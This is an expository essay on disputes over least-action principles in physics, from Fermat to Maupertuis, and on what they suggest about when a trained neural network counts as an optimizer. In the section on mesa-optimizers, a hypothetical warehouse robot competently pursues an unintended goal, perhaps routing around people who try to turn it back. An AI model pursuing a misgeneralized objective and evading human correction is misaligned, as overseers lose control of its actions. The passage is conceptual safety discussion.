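# Disputes over least-action principles and what they teach about defining optimizers

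## What a variational law says, and why it can look like purpose

A variational principle is a law of physics that identifies what actually happens by comparing some quantity across the possible alternatives. Under Fermat's principle in optics, for example, light takes the quickest of all the possible routes between two points. The principle of least action works the same way in mechanics, where the quantity compared is the action, a combination of energy and time. Similar principles appear in electromagnetism, relativity and quantum theory.

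People have argued about such laws since Fermat wrote about light in 1657. The laws are stated in terms of a destination and a best way of reaching it, which sounds like purpose. Terekhovich recounts in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action* (2015) that Leibniz, Maupertuis and Euler attributed nature's economy to the perfection of God. Critics answered that ordinary forces, acting moment by moment, produce the same motions, so the purpose lies only in the wording. A similar question has since come up in research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers produce neural networks by optimization, and the finished networks often behave as if they were pursuing something themselves. The question is when such a network is really an optimizer and when an observer can merely describe it as one.

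### Two ways to state a law of motion

Newton's second law is local, meaning that it gives the next change from the present state. The forces on a ball determine its acceleration, which can be combined with its current position and speed to calculate its position and speed an instant later. Repeating this calculation traces out the whole flight.

A variational law takes different inputs from a Newtonian one. Terekhovich compares the two using a falling apple. In Newton's method, one starts with the apple's initial position and velocity and works out where it will be next. In William Rowan Hamilton's nineteenth-century version of least action, now the standard one, one starts with the place and time of both the start and the finish and works out which path joins them. The physicist Ken Wharton, in *The Universe is not a Computer* (2012), calls these the Newtonian and the Lagrangian schema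 and stresses that an input in one can be an output in the other. To trace a light ray step by step, one needs its starting angle. With Fermat's principle, one supplies both end points, and the angle is part of the answer. Nothing evolves in the second kind of calculation, because each candidate path already covers the whole time from start to finish. Richard Feynman (1964), in *A special lecture*, put the contrast more loosely, saying that with a local law one works forward from moment to moment, whereas a variational law is "a grand statement about the whole path".

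### A ball thrown up and caught

Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball straight up and catches it at the same height 2 seconds later. Take the acceleration due to gravity as 10 metres per second squared and ignore air resistance. By Newton's law, the ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, rises 5 metres, and has a height of 10t − 5t² metres after t seconds.

Hamilton's principle leads to the same curve. At each moment, take the ball's kinetic energy (half its mass times its speed squared) and subtract its potential energy (its mass times gravity times its height). The difference is the Lagrangian. Summing it over the 2 seconds gives one number for the whole flight, the action:

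S = ∫ (½v² − 10h) dt, from t = 0 to t = 2

Every flight that begins in the hand at 0 seconds and ends there at 2 seconds has an action, including flights that no ball ever makes. We can compare some of them by multiplying the true height curve by a factor a. The ball stays in the hand if a = 0, goes half as high as the real ball if a = 0.5, and goes 1.5 times as high if a = 1.5. The speeds change by the same factor, so the kinetic part of the action is proportional to a² and the potential part is proportional to a. The total action is S = 33.3a² − 66.7a, in joule-seconds.

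| Factor a | Peak height (m) | Launch speed (m/s) | Kinetic part | Potential part | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 8.3 | 33.3 | −25 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 33.3 | 66.7 | −33.3 |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 75 | 100 | −25 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 0 |

The action is lowest at a = 1, the flight that Newton's law gives. Feynman explains that climbing early lowers the action, because potential energy is subtracted from kinetic energy. But climbing higher and still returning on time requires more speed, and the added kinetic energy soon raises the action by more than the height lowers it.

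Comparing the true flight only with scaled copies of itself is a fairly weak test. *Least-Action Sandbox*, a handout for a University of Illinois physics course, also tries flights that rise at one constant speed and fall at the same speed. With the numbers above, the best of these peaks at 5 metres, like the true flight, but its action is higher, at −25. No rival does better than the true flight. For a 1 kg ball in uniform gravity, any deviation that is zero at the throw and the catch raises the action by exactly half the square of the deviation's rate of change, summed over the flight, and a sum of squares cannot be negative.

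The word "least" is a little too strong for the general law, which requires only that the action be stationary on the true path. This means that small variations of the path leave the action unchanged to first order. For the ball, whose true path has a = 1, moving a from 1 to 1.1 changes the action by about 0.33, while moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the action by 3. When the shifts are ten times smaller, the change near a = 1 drops to 0.0033, a hundredth of what it was, but the change near a = 0.5 drops only to 0.33, roughly a tenth. The change is therefore proportional to the square of the shift around the true path, and roughly proportional to the shift itself elsewhere.

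The bottom of a valley and the top of a mountain pass are both level in this sense. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) gives the example of a particle sliding freely over a smooth sphere. The particle follows a great circle, which is the shortest route between its end points if it covers less than half the circle. Once the path runs past the point opposite its start, it is longer than some neighbouring routes and shorter than others, which makes it a saddle point. It is never the longest of all its neighbours, because adding wiggles always makes a path longer. Textbooks often claim that the action can be a maximum, and Gray and Taylor note that Lagrange made the same mistake. For the ball in uniform gravity, the action is always a true minimum.

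### The appearance of foresight

A ball's flight can seem purposeful when a variational law describes it, but not when we say that gravity accelerates the ball downward. This is partly because the variational law includes the end of the flight. In *Principle of Least Action Interactive*, Taylor and Tuleja (2003) have the thrower catch an apple after 3 seconds. With gravity still at 10 metres per second squared, the apple on the path of least action now leaves the hand at 15 metres per second instead of 10. The calculation uses the time of the catch to find the launch speed, as though the beginning of the flight depended on its end.

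The principle can also suggest purpose because it identifies the real flight by comparing it with flights that never take place, such as those with a = 0.5 and a = 1.5. Feynman asks whether a particle has to "smell" the neighbouring paths to find out which has less action. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had already objected to the principle for this reason in *Science and Hypothesis*. A molecule free to slide over a surface follows the shortest line, and in the language of least action it "seems to know the point to which we want to take it". Poincaré complained that the principle presents the molecule as a living and free entity, and he thought a better wording would not put final effects in the place of acting causes.

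Poincaré's terms go back to Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* describes an efficient cause as the source of a change and a final cause as what the change is for. When a sculptor makes a bronze statue, the efficient cause is the art of bronze-casting, and the final cause is the statue, for whose sake the sculptor prepares the mould and pours the metal. Later writers on mechanics used "efficient cause" more narrowly, for the earlier event or force that brings about a later event. Explanation by final causes is called teleological, from the Greek *telos*, an end.

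Aristotle's final causes do not require beliefs or desires, so the fact that balls have no minds is not enough to rule out final causes in mechanics. On his account, front teeth grow sharp and back teeth broad because that arrangement is good for the animal, though neither the teeth nor the animal planned it. But Aristotle also held that an end has to be something good, not just the last thing to happen. This condition is harder for the ball to meet, because the catch is merely the last event of its flight. Anyone who wants a final cause here has to find something good about a small action. Economy is the obvious candidate, but it fits awkwardly with saddle points, since a path that goes the long way round a sphere does not economise on anything.

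A plainer reply is also available: a ball that leaves the hand at 15 metres per second comes back after 3 seconds whether or not anyone meant to catch it. The person who sets the problem supplies the end point, and the launch may depend on the catch only in the calculation. The variational law and Newton's law agree on the path, because any path on which the action is stationary under every small variation obeys Newton's law, as Lagrange and Hamilton later showed in general. That agreement does not by itself settle which law explains the other, and much of the later dispute was about this question.

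### Training a network, and three claims about the result

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a network that distinguishes pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Before training, its answers are worthless. The engineers choose a loss function, which measures how far the answers are from the correct ones on a set of labelled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. They then test the network on new pictures, because it can do perfectly on the training pictures by memorising them.

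The usual training algorithm is gradient descent. For each parameter, it calculates how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Engineers often call this algorithm "the optimizer", which can lead people to confuse it with the network it produces.

The ball gives a small example of gradient descent, with the factor a as the only parameter and the action as the loss. At a = 0.5, the slope of the action is −33.3. Each step moves a in the direction opposite to the slope, by the slope times a step size of 0.01, so the first step takes a to 0.83. The next two take it to 0.94 and 0.98, and it keeps approaching 1, where the slope is zero. In general, if gradient descent converges, it converges to a stationary point.

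A computer running this calculation does what the language of least action seemed to attribute to the ball. It calculates the action of flights that never happen and uses the results to pick the next candidate. Wharton observes that the reliable algorithms for problems with both ends fixed all work this way, going through one complete history after another. The ball makes a single flight, which has the least action, but nothing in Newton's account of its motion corresponds to comparing that flight with others.

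Three claims about a neural network are easily confused. The weakest is that optimization produced the network, which is true of practically every network in use. The second is that the network can be described as an optimizer, meaning that its behaviour matches the best choice under some objective, whatever goes on inside. The strongest is that the network is an optimizer by mechanism, meaning that it works partly by comparing options or improving a candidate against an objective.

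Suppose engineers train a network on noughts and crosses until it never loses. Optimization produced the network, and it plays as well as possible, but it may just be a stored table that pairs each position with a move, without ever comparing moves. A hand-written chess program that looks a few moves ahead and scores the outcomes is an optimizer by mechanism, although no training produced it and it will play badly if its scoring is poor. The ball can be described as an optimizer, but it isn't one by mechanism, and optimization didn't produce it.

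Researchers call a trained network that is an optimizer by mechanism a mesa-optimizer, though they have had some trouble defining the term. Much of the literature on whether ordinary training tends to produce one is conjecture. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* imagines gradient descent first producing something like reflexes, some of which later combine into a planning module that sits on top of the rest. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* argues that a sufficiently difficult training objective naturally leads to mesa-optimization, because general machinery for building models and navigating environments is more efficient for a network that must model many complicated ones. These arguments are reasons to look for optimization inside networks, but not evidence that anyone has found it.

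This matters because training acts only on behaviour in the training situations. If a network learns to steer a robot through warehouses where the loading bay is always against the north wall, "reach the loading bay" and "reach the north wall" produce the same loss, so gradient descent has no basis for favouring one over the other. In a building with its bay to the south, a network that consists of reflexes will probably blunder. A network that plans routes to the north wall will still plan them competently, around obstacles it has never met and perhaps around people who try to turn it back. An optimizer by mechanism can therefore skilfully pursue an objective that its makers did not intend, and good behaviour during training would not have revealed the difference.

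Few people in either debate have compared this problem with the dispute over least action, and the comparison is more an interpretation of the two debates than a finding of either. The nearest exception is an argument by the essayist Gwern, which singsongallalong (2025) quotes and disputes in *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles*. Gwern proposes that the most efficient way for a network to predict many kinds of system would be to treat each one as "wanting" to minimise some quantity, and then "think like an agent". Training on rivers and planets could in that way teach a network to reason about goals.

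singsongallalong replies that the trick is much less general than Gwern supposes. A river is one of Gwern's own examples, yet the standard equations of fluid flow do not follow from a variational principle. Friction needs an extra term outside the Lagrangian. Finding the right quantity for an unfamiliar system also tends to require a grasp of its step-by-step behaviour first, which leaves little for the shortcut to save. Feynman would have qualified the point about friction, since friction appears only when one ignores the microscopic details, and the fundamental laws do have a least-action form. But a network that predicts rivers has no access to the molecules, so for Gwern's purpose the objection holds. In any case their disagreement is over what a network might learn about other systems. Whether the network is itself an optimizer, or only looks like one from outside as the ball does, is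 a separate matter.

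## Fermat's least time and the first objections, 1657–1696

A stick half under water looks bent because light changes direction at the surface. Under the law of refraction, the sine of a ray's angle in air divided by the sine of its angle in water is about 4/3, however steeply the ray arrives, with both angles measured from the perpendicular to the surface. René Descartes published this law in 1637 and explained it by comparing light to a moving ball. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat, a judge and mathematician in Toulouse, derived the same law from the assumption that light takes the quickest path. Light speeds up on entering water in Descartes's explanation but slows down in Fermat's. Descartes's followers also doubted that Fermat's derivation was an explanation at all.

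### Descartes's ball

Descartes pictured a player hitting a tennis ball through a thin sheet of cloth (McDonough 2009, *Leibniz on Natural Teleology and the Laws of Optics*). The ball's speed changes by a fixed proportion at the cloth, but its sideways motion stays the same. Claude Clerselier, Descartes's friend and first editor, defended the claim about sideways motion in a letter of 1658, printed in the *Œuvres de Fermat*. He argued that this motion continues because the new medium does not oppose it.

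Call the speeds in air and water v₁ and v₂, and the angles α and β. The sideways part of the speed is v₁ sin α in air and v₂ sin β in water. Setting the two equal gives

sin α / sin β = v₂ / v₁

The ratio is constant, as it should be. But light entering water bends towards the perpendicular, so α is larger than β and v₂ must be larger than v₁. On this account, light travels a third faster in water than in air. Balls slow down in water, so Descartes had to explain why light would not. He held that light is an action passing through a very fine matter in the pores of bodies, and that the soft, loosely joined parts of air impede it more than the parts of water or glass do.

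Fermat thought Descartes' proof was a plain fallacy. In a 1664 letter to an unnamed correspondent (*Fermat à M. de*), he complained that it rested on a comparison between light and a ball, that light moving faster in water went against common sense, and that Descartes had no right to assume the sideways motion stayed unchanged. Agostini (2019), in *La correspondance Clerselier-Fermat à la lumière des polémiques sur la Dioptrique*, recounts an objection from 1637. Descartes believed that light crosses a transparent body instantly, but a ball takes time, so it is not obvious that light should obey the ball's laws of motion.

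### The quickest path

Fermat's approach began in 1657, when the physician Marin Cureau de la Chambre sent him a book on light that used an old principle, that nature always acts by the shortest paths. Heron of Alexandria had applied it to flat mirrors in the first century, showing that the shortest route from a lamp to the mirror and on to an eye makes equal angles with the mirror. Refraction seemed to refute the principle, because a refracted ray bends and a straight line would be shorter.

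Fermat's reply of August 1657, *Fermat à de la Chambre*, proposed that different media resist light to different degrees. If water resists twice as much as air, each metre in water should count double, and the ray should bend at the point that makes the weighted total length smallest. Fermat admitted that finding this point was a hard problem, but he saw no reason not to try, since in his view nature solved it in every refraction. Rashed (2019), in *Fermat et le principe du moindre temps*, points to a forerunner of the idea in the "easiest way" of the eleventh-century scholar Ibn al-Haytham.

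With modern calculus the problem is short. Let the light start at height a above the water and finish at depth b below it, a distance d across. If it enters the water at a distance x across, the journey takes

T = √(a² + x²)/v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²)/v₂

The slope of T with respect to x is sin α/v₁ − sin β/v₂. The slope is zero at the quickest crossing, so

sin α / sin β = v₁ / v₂

Fermat's formula, like Descartes's, gives a constant ratio of sines, but it inverts the ratio of the speeds. It therefore requires light to travel in water at three quarters of its speed in air, whereas Descartes's requires light to travel faster in water.

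A ray starts 1 metre above the water's surface and ends 1 metre below it, 2.083 metres away horizontally. The table gives its travel time for several crossing points, first with light slower in water, as Fermat supposed, and then with light faster in water, as Descartes supposed. One unit of time is the time light takes to cross a metre of air.

| Crossing point (m across) | Length of path (m) | Time if slower in water | Time if faster in water |
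|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 2.917 | 3.472 | 2.500 |
| 1.042 (straight line) | 2.888 | 3.369 | 2.527 |
| 1.333 (actual ray) | 2.917 | 3.333 | 2.604 |
| 1.600 | 2.997 | 3.368 | 2.720 |

The actual ray, with sines of 0.8 in air and 0.6 in water, is about 3 centimetres longer than the straight line but takes about 1 per cent less time, because it covers more of its distance in air, where light is faster. If light were faster in water, as Descartes assumed, the same ray would take longer than the straight line and the quickest path would bend the wrong way, so least time works for refraction only if Descartes was wrong about the speed.

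Fermat put off the calculation for more than four years. Friends who had measured refraction told him that Descartes's ratio was exactly right, and he expected his principle to give a different one. In his letter of 1 January 1662, *Fermat à C. de la Chambre*, he explained that he had reassured himself with the thought that infinitely many ratios lie too close to the true one for any observer to tell them apart. He first showed with a numerical example that light can take less time on a bent path than on a straight one. If light is twice as fast in the upper medium, a straight path 20 units long, half of it in each medium, takes 15 units of time, while a slightly bent path takes about 14.6. He then solved the general problem and got exactly Descartes's ratio. He was so surprised that he repeated the algebra several times. By 1664 he had concluded that Descartes's law was true but that Descartes's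 proof was wrong.

La Chambre, like Descartes, believed that light travels instantaneously, and Fermat's argument did not require him to give this up. In a postscript to the 1662 letter, Fermat pointed out that one can compare degrees of ease or resistance instead of times without changing the demonstration. The geometry requires only a fixed weight per metre in each medium, so it does not determine whether the quantity being saved is time, effort or something else.

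### Clerselier's objections and Fermat's retreat

Clerselier answered on 6 May 1662, in *Clerselier à Fermat*. He praised the geometry but attacked its foundation, the principle that nature acts by the shortest and simplest paths. He wrote that this is only a moral principle, not a physical one, and cannot cause anything. He argued that a body's motion is caused by the force in it and the condition of the bodies that the force acts on. Treating the principle as a cause would mean supposing that nature has knowledge, but he said nature acts "without foresight, without choice, and by a necessary determination".

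Clerselier illustrated the difficulty with a ray that leaves a point M in the air and meets the water at N. The ray would take the same time to reach any point in the water at a given distance from N, so the wish to save time gives it no reason to head for one of them over another, and it might as well go straight on. To turn towards a particular point H, it would have to remember that it had left M with orders to find the quickest way to H, which Clerselier called imaginary.

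This objection is hard to answer if least time is meant as a cause, but it does not refute the claim that the path is in fact the quickest. The sine law requires only the incoming angle and the two speeds, all available at N, and a ray that obeys it takes the quickest path to every point it later passes through in the water. An ordinary cause acting at the surface could therefore produce quickest paths without any memory or orders. Clerselier thought Descartes had already found that cause.

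Clerselier also asked why nature should economise on time when the straight line is shorter and simpler, and "Who then will decide?" Fermat had written in January that nature takes the shortest lines when they take no more time, and otherwise the shortest time, so as to shorten its work. That restates the rule without justifying it. We can identify time as the right quantity by experiment, because minimising length gives the wrong angles, but not from the general idea of economy.

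Clerselier used a ball as a counterexample to the claim that nature always takes the quickest route. A ball that enters water at a slant slows down and bends away from the perpendicular, which is not the quickest route. Fermat knew of the case and had suggested only that the ball's shape or weight might interfere. Clerselier was right on this point, since least time holds for light but not for balls.

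Near the end of the letter, he proposed as a compromise that nature does everything its causes permit, so whatever route it takes is the shortest and quickest possible given those causes. Fermat could have accepted this without giving anything up, but he would have gained nothing, because a ray that went straight on or turned back would satisfy it equally well.

In his reply of 21 May, Fermat gave up any claim to know nature's hidden ways. He left the physics to Descartes's followers and asked to keep the geometry. This was a change from 1658, when, as Agostini notes, he was urging Clerselier to examine the "secret principles" that nature uses in refraction. But he closed with a line from the poet Tasso about a lie so fine that no truth could be beautiful enough to replace it, and suggested that his principle, if false, was a lie of that kind.

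In this retreat, Fermat concedes that least time may not be the reason light bends, but he still claims that light takes the quickest path. Light can therefore be described as an optimizer, whatever produces its motion. The claim is physical as well as geometrical, because it requires light to travel more slowly in water than in air. Nobody could test this in Fermat's lifetime, and in the 1740s Maupertuis still assumed the opposite. In 1850 Léon Foucault and Hippolyte Fizeau compared the two speeds and found that light is slower in water. Fermat did not stay in retreat for long. The proof he wrote out in 1664, also in the *Œuvres de Fermat*, again starts from the principle that nature always acts by the shortest paths.

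### Huygens's waves

The measurement of 1850 refuted Descartes's ball model of light, but it did not show that light aims at anything, because a known mechanism already gave the same speeds and paths as Fermat's principle. Christiaan Huygens had presented this mechanism in 1678 and published it in 1690 in the *Treatise on Light*. He took light to be a disturbance spreading through a medium, in which every point the disturbance reaches becomes the source of a new small wave.

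The ray in the table meets the water at an angle whose sine is 0.8. We can replace the ray with a long straight front at right angles to it, like a sea wave approaching a beach at a slant. When one end of the front touches the water at a point P, the other end still has 0.8 metres of air to cross before it reaches the water at Q, 1 metre further along the surface.

While it covers that distance, a small wave spreads from P into the water. Light travels three quarters as fast in water as in air, so this wave grows to a radius of 0.6 metres. Waves from the points between P and Q start later and are proportionally smaller. When the far end of the front arrives at Q, a straight line drawn from Q to touch the wave from P also touches all the waves in between. That line is the new front, and light in the water travels at right angles to it, at an angle whose sine is 0.6 divided by 1. The sine has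 fallen from 0.8 to 0.6, a ratio of 4/3. The two ends of the front take equal times at any angles and speeds, so sin α/v₁ equals sin β/v₂, which is Fermat's result.

The construction also explains why the path is the quickest. The front marks how far the disturbance has reached at a given moment. Suppose that it reaches a point H after 3.333 units of time, and that some quicker route to H exists. Small waves spread in every direction from every point, so the disturbance would also have taken the quicker route and already passed H, and H would lie behind the front instead of on it. The front must therefore first reach each point by the quickest route.

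Huygens's theory resolves Clerselier's puzzle. Clerselier was right that light from N can reach every point on a circle in the same time, and that circle is Huygens's small wave. The waves from neighbouring points along the surface determine which part of it belongs to the new front. The light needs no information about H, because it spreads to many other places as well. Glick, in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, therefore treats Huygens's theory as a rival explanation, in which Fermat's principle follows from how waves spread.

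In the wave theory, unlike with the thrown ball, something does travel along the slower paths. But the wavefront consists of whatever arrives first, and no part of the process adds up the times and selects the smallest.

Huygens supposed that a single small wave is too feeble to see, and that light becomes visible only where many such waves share a common front. Nineteenth-century physicists gave a better explanation. Where the travel time is stationary, waves that follow neighbouring paths arrive nearly in step and reinforce one another, and elsewhere they largely cancel. This also covers paths whose time is stationary but not least, and Feynman later extended the same reasoning to quantum particles. Huygens proved that ordinary refraction follows the path of least time, but he seems to have believed that the principle failed in Iceland crystal, which splits a ray in two. It holds there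 too, because the waves reinforce one another in the same way.

### Leibniz and the most determined path

Leibniz accepted that light has a mechanism but still defended final causes. He did so in a paper on optics in 1682, in section 22 of the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686) and in the *Tentamen Anagogicum* (1696). He argued that efficient causes and final causes each give a complete explanation of every event in nature, since God chose the laws for their wisdom. In the 1682 paper he denied that a ray deliberates about its route, and said that God made light such that the easiest path results from its nature. Any foresight is then God's, so Clerselier's complaint about attributing knowledge to nature no longer applies.

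Leibniz argued in the *Discourse* that even if efficient causes are sufficient, final causes help in "discovering something useful in physics and medicine". His main example was refraction. He believed that the Dutch mathematician Willebrord Snell, who knew the law before his death in 1626, had found it by looking for the easiest path, and he suspected that Descartes had picked it up in Holland. The evidence for this is poor, and McDonough cites historians who think Descartes more likely found the law independently. Fermat reached the law twenty-five years after it was in print, but his case still gives Leibniz some support, because he got a correct law by searching for the quickest path, with no mechanism to guide him and against his own expectations.

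Curved mirrors posed a more technical problem. Suppose a lamp and an eye are inside a circular mirror with a radius of 1 metre, on a horizontal diameter, each half a metre from the centre on opposite sides. One ray travels 2.236 metres from the lamp to the top of the circle and down to the eye. Moving the point of reflection 30 centimetres along the mirror to either side shortens the route to 2.220 metres. The light therefore takes a longer path than the ones near it, and Descartes's followers thought such cases refuted Fermat.

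Fermat had replied to this in 1657 by arguing that a ray striking a curve behaves as though it struck the flat surface that touches the curve at that point. On a flat mirror touching the top of the circle, the same sideways move lengthens the route to 2.300 metres, so the ray's real route is the shortest. This argument gives correct answers, but McDonough observes that the Cartesians could only see it as a patch on a defective principle.

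Leibniz replaced least time with the principle that light takes the "most determined" path, meaning the one that is unique in its ease, which he measured by multiplying distance by resistance. In the table for the water, crossings at 1.042 and 1.600 metres, on either side of the real ray, take almost exactly the same time. Every crossing near the real one is paired in this way with one on the other side. As the two move closer together, they merge at 1.333 metres, the only crossing without a separate partner. In modern terms, this is where the slope is zero. Paths on either side of a maximum pair off in the same way, so the rule covers the curved mirror without reference to a flat one. The rule also doesn't depend on the speed of light in water, because Leibniz's ease is not a time. This removed the other Cartesian objection, but it also gave up Fermat's prediction that light travels more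 slowly in water, which Foucault and Fizeau later confirmed.

In McDonough's reading, once these repairs had answered the technical objections, Leibniz could defend a thin notion of teleology, in which explaining an event by its outcome requires no mind in the thing explained. This notion avoids the more troublesome commitments of medieval philosophy. McDonough thinks modern philosophers have rejected it too quickly, given how thin their own notions of teleology are. The step from such laws to teleology is disputed. Glick agrees that variational principles can explain events in their own right, but takes them to be constraints on a system's whole history, which need not involve any goal.

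Leibniz's rule that light takes the most determined path makes his case harder to defend in one way. The rule selects the long path in the round mirror, even though that path, like the long way round a sphere, saves nothing. Leibniz could say that God values order more than thrift, but the behaviour of light gives no independent evidence of that.

The thin notion also covers a great deal. McDonough's opening examples of candidates for teleological explanation include a heat-seeking missile swerving to hit its target and a stone falling to its natural place. The missile changes course if its target moves, but if a swimmer moves while light is travelling through the water, the light continues to where the swimmer was, and the swimmer sees by a different ray.

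## Maupertuis, Euler and the claim that nature economises action, 1740–1760

Leibniz required only that light take the most determined path, whether that made some quantity as small or as large as possible. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, a French mathematician and an early champion of Newton in France, made a much stronger claim in a paper he read to the Paris Academy of Sciences in 1744. He named one quantity, the action, and argued that nature always keeps it as small as possible. In 1746, by then president of the Prussian academy in Berlin, he extended the claim from light to all motion and rest and presented it as evidence of a wise creator. Maupertuis had given nature a specific objective, and mathematicians could check whether it was the right one. Veldman (2023), in *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, argues that this checking, rather than experiments or philosophical objections to purpose, brought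 the claim down within about ten years.

In 1740 Maupertuis published a "law of rest" for bodies that forces pull towards fixed centres. When such bodies balance, a certain sum of masses, forces and distances is at a maximum or a minimum, so he already knew that an extreme value need not be a minimum. He recommended the law as a shortcut that would save mathematicians a long deduction, and supported it with many examples. He drew no conclusion from it about God or purpose in nature. He began to insist on minima four years later, when he introduced the idea that nature economises action.

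### The price of a ray of light

Maupertuis believed, like Descartes and Newton, that light travels faster in water than in air, which rules out Fermat's principle of least time. Van den Abbeel (2017) describes his alternative in *The Tension Between the Mathematical and Metaphysical Strands of Maupertuis' Principle*. A ray that bends at the surface does not take the shortest path, and Maupertuis saw no reason why light should minimise time rather than distance. He concluded that it minimises neither and instead takes the path with the least action, which he defined as speed multiplied by distance, added up along the path. He called this quantity the true expense of nature. Mass, which he added to the definition two years later, played no part in the calculation for light.

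Maupertuis's argument does not really lead to his formula, which multiplies distance by speed. Fermat's time also combines the two, as distance divided by speed. Maupertuis's formula gives the correct angles of refraction only if light speeds up when it enters water.

For the crossing in Fermat's problem, with the same distances a, b, d and x and speeds v₁ in air and v₂ in water, the action is

A = v₁√(a² + x²) + v₂√(b² + (d − x)²)

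The slope of A with respect to x is v₁ sin α − v₂ sin β, where α and β are the angles in air and water. Setting it to zero gives sin α / sin β = v₂ / v₁. This is Descartes's formula, which Maupertuis derived by minimising A rather than by comparing light to a moving ball.

For water the ratio of the sines is 4/3. Fermat's light needs 4/3 as long to cross a metre of water as a metre of air, while Maupertuis's light crosses the water at 4/3 of its speed in air. Both men therefore count a metre of water as 4/3 metres of air, and both minimise the same expression:

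length in air + 4/3 × length in water

The table gives the two quantities for a ray that starts 1 metre above the water and ends 1 metre below it, 2.083 metres away horizontally. The speed in air is set to 1.

| Cost | Speed in water | Straight line | Actual ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (Fermat) | 3/4 | 3.369 | 3.333 |
| Action (Maupertuis) | 4/3 | 3.369 | 3.333 |
| Time | 4/3 | 2.527 | 2.604 |
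| Action | 3/4 | 2.527 | 2.604 |

Fermat's and Maupertuis's rows are identical, as they would be for every other path between the two points, so no one could tell from measuring the rays, however carefully, whether light minimised time or action. Each man could also use his own assumption about light's speed to show that the other had the wrong quantity, as the last two rows illustrate. The question stayed open until 1850, when Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. At that slower speed, the actual ray has more of Maupertuis's action than the straight line does.

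Maupertuis's formula does suit some moving bodies. Suppose a puck slides without friction across a high table, down a short ramp and on across a lower table. It gains speed on the ramp and turns towards the perpendicular, as Descartes thought light did, and its path has the least action. Maupertuis had found a good rule for particles while trying to explain light. He had warned of this kind of mistake in the 1744 paper, where he wrote that reasoning from purposes can lead us astray because we know too little about nature's goals and may choose the wrong quantity as the one it economises.

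### A better proof of God

Maupertuis's 1746 paper begins by attacking others' arguments for a creator. Newton had inferred a designer from the orderly motion of the planets. Maupertuis replied that such order is extremely improbable by chance but not impossible, and that a physical cause might be found. He also found the fitness of animals unconvincing as evidence, since chance could have produced countless kinds, of which only those able to meet their own needs survived. He objected to naturalists' wonder at the development of the fly on the grounds that it produces an insect that annoys people until a bird or a spider eats it.

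Maupertuis looked for evidence of God in laws that hold everywhere, and wrote that "We should not seek the supreme Being in little details". Meer, in *Between Old and New Teleology. Kant on Maupertuis' Principle of Least Action*, describes this as a deliberate break between two kinds of teleology. The older kind started from particular things, such as the build of an animal or the structure of the earth, while Maupertuis wanted to start from general laws of nature. Starting from general laws protected him from awkward cases like the fly, but it also required the law to hold without exception.

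Maupertuis proposed to deduce the laws of motion from the attributes of an all-powerful and all-wise being, and then compare them with the observed laws. He suggested that a match would be the strongest proof that such a being exists. But Van den Abbeel finds no strict deduction in the paper. A wise creator might well be thrifty, but it does not follow that the quantity to economise is mass times speed times distance. Maupertuis relied on experience to find that formula, and he adjusted it to each problem. The agreement between his principle and the known laws is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if he had predicted them.

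### Euler's version

Leonhard Euler, the leading mathematician in Berlin, had reached the principle independently, probably before Maupertuis did. He published it in 1744 in an appendix to a book on curves that maximise or minimise some quantity. Euler's version concerned a single particle moving under forces such as gravity, where the particle's speed depends only on its position and initial energy. He asserted that the sum of speed times distance along the particle's path is a minimum.

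Suppose someone throws a 1 kg ball at 22.4 metres per second and hits a target 40 metres away at the same height. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, a fairly flat throw takes 2 seconds and peaks at 5 metres. To apply Euler's principle, we compare this arc with other curves from the thrower to the target, giving the ball on each curve the speed that its starting energy allows at each height. The arc has an action of 867 joule-seconds. A straight line to the target is shorter but has a larger action, 894 joule-seconds, because the ball on the arc travels more slowly while it is high up. All these curves have the same energy but may take different times. Hamilton later compared paths that take the same time but may differ in energy.

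Euler hoped that someone would derive the principle from metaphysics, through an inquiry "into the innermost laws of Nature and final causes", but he did not claim to have done so himself. He thought it would be a long time before anyone could work out from first principles which quantity nature minimises in each of its effects, and that mathematicians would first have to collect the right formulas for a great many cases. Maupertuis's paper seemed to supply what Euler was hoping for, and Euler always credited him with the discovery.

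### Clay, steel and a lever

In 1746 Maupertuis added mass to the definition of action and set out to derive the laws of collision. Suppose a 1 kg lump of clay moving at 3 metres per second hits a 2 kg lump at rest and sticks to it. If the two then move together at an unknown speed x, the light lump has changed its speed by 3 − x and the heavy one by x. Maupertuis multiplied each mass by its change of speed and by the distance a body moving at that speed would cover in one unit of time. Over one second, that distance numerically equals the change of speed, so the total is (3 − x)² + 2x².

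| Common speed (m/s) | Share of the 1 kg lump | Share of the 2 kg lump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.5 | 6.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The total is smallest at 1 metre per second, which is correct. The momentum, mass times speed, is 3 both before and after the collision.

Maupertuis calculated this total differently from the action of a ray of light. For the ray, he compared paths and added up speed times distance along each one, whereas here he compared final speeds and added up the squares of the changes in speed. If we apply the earlier definition to the joined lumps, their action in each second after the collision is 3x², which is smallest if they stop. The unit of time is also arbitrary. According to the historian Beeson, whom Van den Abbeel cites, the problem does not require it, and Maupertuis used it because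 it gave him a convenient quantity to minimise.

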